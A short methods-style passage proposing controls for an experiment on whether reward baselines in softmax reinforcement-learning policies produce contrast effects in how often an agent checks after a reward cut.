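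Just after the reward is cut, an outdated running average might make the number of checks vary more without causing contrast, as a reference reward that starts too high does. The experimenters should therefore measure how much the number of checks varies as well as its average. They should also repeat the training with smaller steps and more answers per update. If this shrinks a difference between baselines towards zero, the difference came from noisy updates, as the statistical view predicts.

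Researchers could also run a transfer test on the saved copies if training had included several separate pairs of options. A softmax policy can reverse its preferences with or without a baseline, so a reversal in every group would not be surprising. If the reversal were larger in the groups with a baseline, and remained larger with small steps, that would be the first direct sign that the baseline affects relative preferences.

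Finding no contrast would mean little if the task could not detect it. The experimenters should include a policy they expect to show contrast, such as one with memory that has trained on alternating rich and poor periods. If that policy made fewer checks after a fall from rich to poor and the others did not, the others' lack of contrast would be informative.
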